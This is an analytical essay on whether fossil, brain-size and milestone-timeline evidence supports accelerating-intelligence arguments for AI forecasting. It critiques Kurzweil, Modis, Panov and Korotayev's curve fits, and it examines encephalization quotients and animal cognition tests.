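# Does the evolutionary record support arguments from accelerating intelligence in AI forecasting?

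## What is the argument from accelerating evolution?

The argument from accelerating evolution is a way of forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) based on the distant past. Its proponents hold that intelligence, or evolutionary innovation more broadly, has advanced faster and faster since life began, that human technology continued this acceleration after biology, and that AI will carry it further. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form in 2001. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have used parts of the same history to make quite different arguments. The evidence comes from paleontology, comparative anatomy and archaeology, and researchers mostly collected it for reasons unrelated to AI.

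Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the acceleration argument runs:

1. Cognitive capacity, or the rate of evolutionary innovation, has risen at a rising rate.
2. The cause of that rise is still at work, or has passed from biology to technology.
3. So AI progress should speed up too.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and fossils and dates can provide direct evidence for or against it. Premise 2 is a claim about causes. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil proposes feedback as the cause, with each stage of evolution producing better methods that the next stage uses. For example, DNA gave living things a protected record of their design that further experiments could build on, and engineers now use computers to design computers.

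Without some such cause, premise 1 only describes a trend, which may not continue. Yudkowsky makes this point against Kurzweil with an example from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed tried to exploit the trade-off, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Similarly, acceleration in the fossil record would be little evidence about AI unless its cause also drives AI research.

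The acceleration argument is also easy to confuse with the "intelligence explosion" argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in the 1960s. Good argued that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design better ones still. His argument doesn't depend on past trends. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists accelerating change and the intelligence explosion as separate ideas, and judges that long-run historical data can probably neither support nor refute the second. So a fast AI transition could still happen even if premise 1 were completely false.

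### Kurzweil, Hanson and Yudkowsky

Kurzweil (2001) bases his argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* on a timeline. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal forms more than half a billion years ago) took tens of millions, the evolution of *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and a new technology now takes a few years. He concludes that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

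*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) compares growth rates in successive eras. The largest animal brains grew with a roughly steady doubling time, as did the hunting, farming and industrial economies that followed, and each doubling time was far shorter than the one before. Hanson calculates that if growth speeds up again by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to three weeks.

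Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks mainly at the short step from apes to humans. He sees no sign that each improvement to hominid brains took evolution longer than the last, and infers that minds able to redesign themselves would improve very fast.

The same evidence can affect these versions differently. Steady growth broken by a few sudden changes of pace would count against Kurzweil, who thinks the process has "continuously accelerated", but it is what Hanson describes. Yudkowsky could accept that hominid brains improved at a constant rate, because in his version the acceleration comes from AI working on itself. The fossils matter to his argument only as evidence that returns on better brains did not diminish steeply.

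### Shapes of growth

People use "accelerating" for several kinds of growth that lead to very different forecasts. In linear growth, a quantity increases by the same amount in every period. In exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In stepwise growth, the quantity stays level for a long time, jumps, and stays level again.

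| Time | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | infinite | 8 |

The hyperbolic column is 6 ÷ (6 − time). It takes 3 periods to go from 1 to 2, another 1.5 to reach 4, and another 0.75 to reach 8. It lags behind even the linear column until time 5, when the two are equal, so the faster growth that follows can be predicted from the shrinking doubling time but not from the size of the values.

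On a logarithmic plot, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiplications, exponential growth is a straight line. Linear growth flattens out, hyperbolic growth bends upward until it is vertical, and stepwise change still looks like a staircase. Hanson's eras would form a chain of straight lines, each steeper than the one before.

A straight line on such a plot shows growth at a constant percentage rate. The amount gained each year keeps increasing, so in one sense the line does prove acceleration, as some people claim. But extending it into the future gives no reason to expect AI's doubling times to get shorter, which is what most people worried about a sudden AI transition have in mind.

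The shape of the growth curve depends on how strong the feedback is. Sandberg discusses an equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ its rate of growth, g a constant and φ the strength of the feedback. Growth is linear when φ = 0 and exponential when φ = 1. Any φ above 1 sends X to infinity in finite time; the hyperbolic column above is the case φ = 2 with g = 1/6. Kurzweil describes "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is faster than exponential growth, so it bends upward on a logarithmic plot, but unlike hyperbolic growth it stays finite at every date. His example is computing speed per dollar, which by his figures doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

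Yudkowsky gives an example of how feedback could produce the hyperbolic shape. Suppose computer speeds double every 18 months while humans design the chips. If the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that takes 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. He offers this as a deliberately naive extrapolation and doesn't believe the numbers, though he thinks the direction is right.

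### AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how fast and how smoothly that would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as summarized in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other forecasters use different start and end points. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks a series of milestones that includes both the full automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually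 every cognitive task. Because of these differences, two people who both predict a "fast takeoff" may still disagree about most of what will happen.

The speed matters mainly because it determines how much time people have to react. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists problems that rapid progress would bring close together, including new weapons, a seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, and the legal standing of digital beings. If AI systems do most AI research, much of the acceleration could also happen inside laboratories before outsiders see its effects in the economy. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes from the ape–human case that a society that waits until AI is slightly better than people at everything may have very little time left.

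Forecasters in 2026 also have direct measurements of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of AI research decisions made by human researchers and by Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Evidence from evolution now has to add something to figures like these, so its quality matters more than it did when Kurzweil wrote.

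### The evidence and its time scale

Brains rarely fossilize, but skulls do, and researchers can estimate brain size fairly well from the volume of the braincase (endocranial volume). They can learn much less from it about how the brain was wired. In living animals, researchers can test behavior and count neurons. But all living species are equally modern, so comparing a lizard with a monkey does not compare an early stage of evolution with a late one.

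Stone tools record only behavior that left durable objects, and the long archaeological record of them comes almost entirely from hominins (humans and all extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees). Dated transitions, such as the origin of complex cells or multicellular organisms, reach furthest back, but they are few, their dates are often imprecise, and someone has to decide which events to include.

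The starting dates below come from the chart of the International Commission on Stratigraphy (2024), which defines the units of geological time. The commission's June 2026 update did not change any of these dates. The Quaternary is the latest part of the Cenozoic, and the Holocene is the latest part of the Quaternary.

| Interval | Began (million years ago) | Relevant events |
|---|---|---|
| Hadean | 4,567 | Earth forms |
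| Archean | 4,031 | Earliest widely accepted traces of life |
| Proterozoic | 2,500 | Complex cells, later many-celled bodies |
| Paleozoic | 538.8 | Animals become common as fossils |
| Mesozoic | 251.9 | Dinosaurs, early mammals |
| Cenozoic | 66.0 | Mammals and birds diversify |
| Quaternary | 2.58 | Most of the growth in hominin brains |
| Holocene | 0.0117 | Farming, cities, industry |

Geologists divided the geologic time scale where they could tell one body of rock from another, and younger rocks, with more and better fossils, allow finer divisions. The Proterozoic lasted almost 2 billion years, the Paleozoic 287 million, the Mesozoic 186 million, and the Cenozoic has lasted 66 million so far. Treating these divisions as evolutionary milestones would make evolution appear to accelerate.

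### Measuring brains against bodies

Large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is a common correction: an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. The usual formula goes back to the paleoneurologist Harry Jerison, and *The Brain of the Domestic Bos taurus* is one of many studies that still use his constants:

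expected brain mass in grams = 0.12 × (body mass in grams)^(2/3)

*Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* gives masses that can be used in the formula. A 70 kg human has an expected brain mass of 0.12 × 70,000^(2/3), or about 204 grams. The actual brain weighs around 1,350 grams, so the EQ is 1,350 ÷ 204, or about 6.6. With a body mass of 65 kg, the EQ is 7.0. A 46 kg chimpanzee has an expected brain mass of about 154 grams and an actual mass of 382 grams, so its EQ is about 2.5.

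Researchers use different exponents to calculate EQ. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* uses two formulas for fossil whales, one with an exponent of 0.56 and the other with 0.75. For the same human and chimpanzee, these formulas give a human EQ of 7.2 or 5.7 and a chimpanzee EQ of 2.6 or 2.2. The gap between the species remains under both formulas because their bodies are similar in size. In a lineage (a line of descent followed through time) whose members grew ten times heavier, the choice of exponent could change the apparent trend in EQ. Fossils add a further complication because researchers must use endocranial volume in place of brain size and estimate body mass. *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* replaces Jerison's curve with one fitted to its own sample, taking account of how closely the species are related.

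EQ does not measure intelligence either. In the pig study, one-day-old piglets had an EQ of 2.42, close to the chimpanzee's, while adult pigs had an EQ of 0.38. EQ falls because a pig's body grows more than its brain does, not because the pig loses most of its intelligence. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* rejects the EQ approach outright, partly because EQ applies one scaling rule to groups of animals whose biology differs. That may be too harsh for comparisons among close relatives of similar size, where EQ and brain volume often give similar results. A trend that appears in only one of the two measures deserves suspicion.

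### What would count for and against the argument

Premise 1 would gain support if researchers measured the same trait in the same way throughout and found that its rate of change rose over time. For instance, they might find that hominin braincases grew by a larger percentage in each successive hundred thousand years. Similar patterns in other lineages, such as whales, elephants or crows, would make the case much stronger, since a speed-up in hominins alone isn't evidence about evolution in general. Shrinking gaps between major transitions would also count, provided that researchers defined "major transition" before looking at the dates.

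Long stretches with little change would count against the premise, as would rises in some lineages alongside declines in others. An apparent acceleration would also count against it if the acceleration disappeared when a different person compiled the list of events, or if it depended on comparing rates over short recent intervals with rates over long ancient ones. Long intervals average out reversals that short ones can capture, so recent change will tend to look faster even if nothing has sped up.

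Hanson estimates that maximum animal brain size doubled about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, or roughly 16 times in all. The doubling time stays constant, even though the curve steepens toward the present on an ordinary plot. So even if the estimate is right, it doesn't support a forecast in which AI's doubling times get shorter.

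## Do timelines of evolutionary milestones show real acceleration?

The best-known evidence for premise 1 is a chart that appears in several versions in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The main version is titled "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is an event, such as the first many-celled life or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows the event's age, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event on the list. One version dates stone tools to 2.2 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago, so the point for stone tools is at 2.2 million years on the horizontal axis and about 1.6 million years on the vertical axis.

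Both axes are logarithmic, because on ordinary axes everything after the dinosaurs would be crowded into one corner. The points fall close to a straight line. The time from each event to the next is roughly proportional to the event's age, so more recent events are closer together.

### Where the lists came from

Kurzweil took the dates for one version from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects the conclusion Kurzweil draws from them. According to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), Modis gathered 302 milestones from timelines in several disciplines and sorted them by date into a histogram. He took the peak of each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and Kurzweil used all of them except the Big Bang.

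Modis acknowledges that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. He also says that one came without dates, which he filled in himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some of the data came from an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class.

The bins in his histogram are also wider for older events, so they merge old events much more readily than recent ones. The Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, insects, amphibians and reptiles share one milestone at 430 million years ago, although the Cambrian began more than 100 million years earlier. Nuclear energy and the Internet are separate milestones, though they are 45 years apart.

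Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" at about the same time. *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov 2005) proposes that they follow a regular law, and extends it backward to estimate that the chemistry leading to life took 5 to 7 billion years. The Earth is less than 5 billion years old, so most of that chemistry would have had to happen elsewhere.

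The table sorts both lists by age, with each row covering a tenfold range. Where Panov gave a range of dates, the table uses the midpoint.

| Years before 2000 | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion or more | Milky Way; life; complex cells; many-celled life | Life; oxygen crisis |
| 100 million to 1 billion | Cambrian explosion; mammals; flowering plants | Cambrian explosion; rise of reptiles |
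| 10 to 100 million | Primates and asteroid impact; first hominids; orangutans | Rise of mammals; rise of apes |
| 1 to 10 million | Split from chimpanzees; stone tools | First hominids; stone tools |
| 100,000 to 1 million | *Homo sapiens*; fire; human DNA types; modern humans | Fire; standardized tools; Neanderthal culture |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Rock art; fire-starting; farming | Upper Paleolithic; farming |
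| 1,000 to 10,000 | Writing; Greek democracy; zero and decimals | Cities; empires; Middle Ages |
| 100 to 1,000 | Printing; steam engine; modern physics | Printing; steam and electricity |
| 10 to 100 | DNA, transistor and nuclear energy | Information revolution |
| Under 10 | Internet | Fall of the communist bloc |

Every row except the last two has two to four entries from each list. The top row covers 9 billion years and the row for printing and steam covers 900 years, yet they contain about the same number of events.

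### Korotayev's fit

The most thorough analysis of these lists is by Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He could not trace the dates behind Kurzweil's main chart, so he used the version based on Modis. Following Panov, he turned each wait into a rate by dividing one year by the number of years until the next milestone. He then searched for the curve, and the end date, that fitted the rates best. With t as the calendar year, the result was:

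rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t) milestones per year

The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around AD 29, one per century around 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029. R², which measures how closely a curve follows the data and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.999. Panov's list gave nearly the same curve, with a constant of about 1.9, an end date of 2027 and the same R².

This is hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, and Korotayev is right to correct him.

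Korotayev reads 2027–2029 as an inflection, after which change slows down in the long run, rather than as the point where the rate of change becomes infinite. He draws on the example of world population, which also grew hyperbolically for a long time but left its curve in the early 1970s, decades before the date at which the formula would have made it infinite. He thinks the slowdown in the rate of change has already begun. He may be right, but his view rests on the population analogy and on separate evidence of slowing growth, because the fit would look the same whether or not the curve was about to bend.

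Korotayev writes that he at first seriously doubted the lists and objected to many of the dates and choices of event. He changed his mind because two lists, compiled by different people from different sources, both closely fitted almost the same equation. The case for real acceleration in the timelines depends largely on whether that was a good reason.

### Why such fits come easily

Suppose each event on a list is 1/k as old as the one before. An event of age a is then followed by one of age a/k, and the wait between them is a − a/k, or a(k − 1)/k. The rate is one divided by the wait:

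rate = [k/(k − 1)] / a

This is exactly the form of Korotayev's equation, with ages counted back from the end date. Take four events with ages of 1000, 500, 250 and 125 years, so that k = 2:

| Age of event | Wait for the next | Rate per year | Rate × age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 500 | 1/500 | 2 |
| 500 | 250 | 1/250 | 2 |
| 250 | 125 | 1/125 | 2 |
| 125 | list ends | | |

The hyperbola fits perfectly, with a constant of 2, whatever the four events are. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to a k of about 1.95, so each milestone is a little over half as old as the one before it.

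Two people who each choose twenty-odd events to cover several billion years will get similar constants, because the number of events largely determines k. Spreading 100 events over the same range in the same way would give a k of about 1.2 and a constant of about 6. The constant also depends on which point in each interval the rate is assigned to. Korotayev uses the start, and he notes that using the middle brings the constant closer to 1 than to 2.

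The end date has a similar explanation. In the exact case, the time from the last event to the "singularity" is the last interval divided by k − 1. In the example, the last interval is 125 years and k is 2, so the singularity comes 125 years after the final event. Panov's last two dates, 1950 and 1991, are 41 years apart, and his fitted constant implies a k of about 2.13. The rule gives 41 ÷ 1.13, or 36 years after 1991, which is 2027, the same date Korotayev found with his full fit. The Modis–Kurzweil list is less regular near its end, and the rule gives about 2042 where the fit gives 2029. In both cases, a list compiled around 2000 with its last entries about forty years apart produces a singularity in the first half of the twenty-first century.

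The R² of 0.999 is so high because the rates span a wide range, from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million. Counting back from 2029, every event on the Modis–Kurzweil list is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next one, so rate × age must lie between about 1.3 and 3. R² compares the spread in rate × age with the spread in the rates, and a roughly twofold variation barely lowers it when the rates cover a range that wide.

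The R² is also high partly because both axes use the same dates. If the next event has already happened, the wait for it can't be longer than the first event's age, so no point can lie above the diagonal of Kurzweil's chart. A point falls far below the diagonal only when two events are very close together relative to their age, and people who compile milestone lists tend to merge such pairs. Modis himself warns against relying on high correlations, in a criticism of Kurzweil's use of US economic data. He points out that two straight lines, one nearly vertical and the other nearly horizontal, correlate perfectly even though neither usefully describes the other.

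A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), gave essentially the same derivation twelve years before Korotayev's paper. The post plotted the Modis data on ordinary axes, where the few oldest events dominate, and got an R² of only 0.7.

The fit still shows that the milestones are spaced about evenly on a logarithmic timeline. Events at equal intervals, with ages of 1000, 900, 800 and so on, would have a constant rate and would not produce a hyperbola. But the table of the two lists already showed the logarithmic spacing, so the equation adds no independent evidence of acceleration.

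### In the world or in the list?

The even spacing has two broad explanations. Important events may really have become more frequent, at a rate inversely proportional to the time remaining, or people may choose events in a way that produces this spacing from almost any history.

The AI researcher Schmidhuber offers a mechanism for the second in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He begins with his own list, which measures time in 80-year lifetimes and places the turning points of human history 2⁹, 2⁸, 2⁷ and so on down to one lifetime before 2040. He then cautions that he was born in 1963 and would very much like to witness the convergence, which may have led him to notice the patterns that suit him. He also suggests that individual and collective memory give equal space to exponentially longer periods, so that what happened two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much room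 as what happened four to eight lifetimes ago. If history books allocate space this way, their chapter headings will be evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline even if nothing has sped up.

His example is a historian in the year 1525. Western printing had appeared around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. The intervals halve, so history should converge around 1540. (The rule above agrees: with k = 2, the end comes one more interval of 24 years after the last event.)

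Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) repeats the exercise for 1906, with the printing press, steam engine, railroad, telegraph, telephone and radio. By that chart, people would have transcended biology around 1945. The six events were chosen to make a point, but they are hard to dismiss as trivial, and the last four are only 18 to 40 years apart. Korotayev's formula gives one milestone every 75 to 110 years for the same part of the nineteenth century. Seen from 2000, most of these events have dropped off the list or merged with their neighbors. Kurzweil counts "telephone, electricity, radio" as one event, and Technology Liberation Front objects that splitting it into three would spoil his straight line.

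Modis raised the same doubt about his own data in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, asking whether there may have been no acceleration at all. Someone had told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He thought fading memory alone would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration.

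Modis (2025) has since answered his own objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the few most important events should be remembered however old they are, and that his forecasts depend mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for people to have forgotten anything so large. This is a fair reply to the worry about forgetting. It is a weaker reply to the worry about merging, because events that people remember, such as the telegraph, can still be merged with others into a single milestone. It also leaves the forecast depending mainly on six dates, to which he fits a curve with three adjustable constants.

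### Does it matter that two lists agree?

Korotayev answers all such doubts by arguing that the lists are independent. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's project, and their bibliographies had no items in common. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev finds that the lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and he thinks these differences make the match between the equations more impressive.

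The two lists have the same spacing but mostly different events. The differences are good evidence that neither man copied the other, but one would expect the events to match if both men had identified the same real turning points. Acceleration could produce this pattern if important events are so plentiful that each man drew a different sample from events that really were becoming more frequent. Shared habits of selection could produce it too, so the pattern does little to decide between the two explanations.

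Both lists begin billions of years ago and end within their compilers' lifetimes. Both also narrow their subject from all life to animals, then apes, then hominins, then a few civilizations, and finally modern technology. Neither list's later entries include a whale, a bird of the last 60 million years or a social insect. A compiler who keeps narrowing to a smaller and better-documented subject will find events closer and closer together. Modis concedes something like this when he writes that his analysis largely overlooks change in other parts of the universe.

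A more specific problem with Panov's list is that it follows the conventional division of the past into periods. It places revolutions at the beginning of the Paleozoic, Mesozoic, Cenozoic, Neogene and Quaternary, then uses archaeologists' divisions of the Stone Age and historians' divisions into antiquity, Middle Ages and modern period. Geologists, archaeologists and historians all divide recent time more finely, so Panov's list could inherit that pattern even if it shared no references with Modis.

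The two versions of Modis's list put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* and the domestication of fire in opposite orders. The earlier version dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and fire to 325,000, while the 2025 version dates fire to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* to about 267,000. These dates moved by a factor of about two, but the milestones are still spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The list in Modis's 2012 chapter puts agriculture, at 19,200 years ago, before techniques for starting fire, at 11,000. Korotayev found the early date for agriculture in another of Modis's articles, took it for a misprint, and used the opposite order. His curve would be the same either way, because it depends only on the dates.

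The two explanations predict different results for lists from other centuries. If the acceleration is real and has a fixed end date, a careful list from 1900 should point to about the same date as one from 2000. If it comes from how people choose events, the end date should shift with when the list was compiled. Korotayev mentions one early case, the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated a singularity for 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The 2025 date fits a real acceleration, while 1921 fits an effect of how people choose events. More recently, Sergey Grinchenko got 1981 in a 2001 paper, and Panov got 2004 from the same list that gave Korotayev 2027. Method alone can evidently shift the date by more than twenty years, so a proper test would need to apply a single method to many old timelines.

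Some of the acceleration must be real. Even Technology Liberation Front calls it obvious that technology changes faster than species evolve, and that recent technology has changed faster than ancient technology. This supports at least one large increase in pace, when culture took over from genes, but not a smooth acceleration that was already under way among single-celled organisms. The straight line on the chart suggests that longer acceleration, and Kurzweil needs it to treat AI as the next step in a four-billion-year process. The milestone lists are poor evidence for it because they would probably look much the same without it.

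### Should the line already have reached zero?

The blogger Kevin Drum raised a simpler objection in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* in 2005. He generally agreed with Kurzweil about AI, but he noticed that the line on the chart stopped about 30 years short of the present. When he extended it to the month before he wrote, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart, which was plainly not happening.

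Kurzweil answered by email that a line on a log-log plot can't be extended, and that the plot was meant only to show past acceleration. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) calls the extension "utterly invalid". He says that to project a trend, one has to plot the quantity on a logarithmic axis against time on a linear one, and then check that nothing will halt the growth. He adds that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer can't easily see past, and that he never meant a point of infinity.

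Kurzweil is right that this chart can't be extended into the future, because its horizontal axis measures time before the present. The line falls to zero at whatever date the author chose as "the present", so on a chart made in 1906 it would have fallen to zero in 1906. Drum's weekly inventions result from that choice. Korotayev avoids the problem by estimating the end date from the data, although, as the rule for the last interval shows, that date still depends heavily on where the list stops.

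But if, as this defense holds, the chart shows only that change sped up in the past, then "Countdown to Singularity" is the wrong title for it, and Kurzweil's forecast has to rest on his other charts, of computing costs and of how fast people adopted new technologies. The milestones are then evidence only for premise 1, and they are weak evidence for it.

### Modis's forecasts and the arrival of AI

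Modis made forecasts that could turn out wrong, which Kurzweil declined to do. He defines the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all his milestones are equally important. The change a milestone brings is therefore inversely proportional to the time until the next one. He often calls this quantity "complexity", but he calculates it entirely from dates and measures nothing about organisms or societies.

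In 2012, Modis fitted two curves to the results. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings roughly twice as much change as the last, so the time between milestones keeps halving. This is equivalent to Korotayev's hyperbola, because growth that is exponential per milestone is hyperbolic per year, and it also reaches infinity at a finite date. The other curve, the growth rate of a logistic (S-shaped) process, rises just as steeply at first, then peaks and declines.

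| Curve | Next milestones after the Internet (1995) |
|---|---|
| Exponential, Modis in 2012 | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021 |
| Hyperbola, from Korotayev's formula taken literally | about 2012, 2020, 2024 |
| Logistic, Modis in 2012 | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| Logistic with AI added in 2023, Modis in 2025 | 2050–2052, 2085–2092, 2142–2163 |

On the exponential curve, milestones would be arriving every six days by 2022. A later update by Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reports that none of the three milestones the curve placed in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. He took this to confirm the logistic curve, whose next milestone was due around 2033 and might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

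In his June 2025 paper, Modis counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet or the printing press and dates it to 2023. That is 28 years after the Internet, whereas the exponential curve predicted a wait of 14 years and the logistic curve 38. The logistic curve was closer, but in its first real test the milestone came ten years earlier than it predicted. Modis refitted the logistic curve with AI included and still finds that the world is at the peak, with longer waits between milestones to come.

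Under this definition of change, AI's earlier-than-expected arrival retroactively raised the Internet's contribution to complexity. AI's own contribution can't be measured until the next milestone arrives, so Modis takes its value, slightly above the Internet's, from the fitted curve. His forecast that complexity will decline after AI therefore follows from the logistic shape he chose and doesn't take AI's effects into account.

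Few people compiling a list of milestones in 2026 would leave out the advances in AI since 2022. But whether AI confirms or refutes a given curve depends on the date assigned to it, which is a matter of judgment. Modis dates milestones from when society began to feel their impact. Someone else might date AI from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and find that this date closely matches the hyperbola. Modis also judged that no milestone occurred in 2008, 2015 or 2018, but someone who considers the smartphone or gene editing a milestone could disagree.

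Modis tried to make the selection less personal. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, and four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions. The rest of his 128 milestones came from four lists. Three dated from his 2002 study, so they can't have included an AI breakthrough of 2023. The fourth was a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. The selection of the AI breakthrough, the entry that matters most to the new forecast, therefore depended on Modis, possibly a few colleagues, and ChatGPT, which was itself part of that breakthrough.

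AI may well prove to be a milestone, but Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, notes that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. His own list illustrates the problem. One of its latest entries is a mathematical theory of universal AI, from his own field, and he asks in the same line whether anyone will later consider it a milestone. Modis's 2025 list puts AI and social media in a single entry.

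If Schmidhuber is right about memory, someone compiling a list of milestones in 2100 will probably combine the Internet and AI into one entry, and the 28-year gap Modis measured between them will disappear. The 2025 list already does this for the years around 1900, combining electricity, radio, the telephone, television, the car, the airplane, Einstein and the First World War into one milestone.

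## When did large brains and flexible intelligence evolve in animals?

Brain size is a fairer test of premise 1 than a list of milestones, because researchers can measure it in much the same way in a fossil whale and a living monkey, and can date the fossils independently. But the history of brain size shows how intelligence evolved only to the extent that bigger brains make animals more intelligent, and researchers still disagree about how much they do.

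### Brain size, EQ and test results

In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared eight measures of brain size in primates to see which best predicted general cognitive ability. They took their ability scores from an earlier study, in which some species consistently beat others across a broad range of tasks. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the size of the whole brain predicted the scores well, as did the size of the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. Measures that corrected for body size, as EQ does, did not predict them well, which counts against using EQ to compare cognitive ability across primates.

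Deaner still thought some correction for body size was probably necessary, because men generally have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ, and elephants and whales have larger brains than people. But he thought *completely* controlling for body size was almost certainly a mistake.

Evan MacLean and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2014, with 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes their two tasks. In one, the animal learns to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food. The experimenters then swap in a transparent cylinder, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the cylinder. In the other, the animal learns to find food in one place, watches the experimenters move it to another, and fails if it searches the old place. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best.

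These tests are undemanding, though. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that they don't measure self-control in the usual sense of giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Some animals with very small brains also do well on them. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, gave the cylinder test to great tits, whose brains have 3% of the volume of a raven's and 0.1% of a chimpanzee's. The birds averaged 80%, almost level with crows and apes. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* reports similar success in guppies, whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's sample. Success on the cylinder test is therefore poor evidence of when flexible intelligence evolved.

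EQ is also an unreliable measure of intelligence. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) lists EQs of 2.4 to 4.8 for capuchin monkeys and 1.5 to 3 for gorillas and chimpanzees, although researchers often consider the apes more capable. Absolute brain size can also mislead, since gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size did predict success at solving problems, but it calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial".

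*A farewell to EQ* suggests a compromise for primates, which is to correct brain size for body size, but by less than EQ does. It compares males and females in species whose males are much bigger, and estimates that brain mass rises with roughly the 0.27 power of body mass. By that estimate, an animal ten times heavier needs 1.9 times as much brain to run its body, compared with 4.6 times under Jerison's formula. The smaller correction fits the results of cognitive tests better than EQ does.

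In fossils, too, a rise in EQ means more if the brain grew than if the body merely shrank.

### Crows, parrots and neuron counts

Birds are the best-known exceptions to any rule based on brain size. A crow's brain weighs 6 to 15 grams, according to Mahon. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that the three crow species resisted the impulse to grab about as well as great apes. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that absolute brain size predicted scores among the birds, so the rule failed only when birds were compared with primates. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the similarity extends to harder tests.

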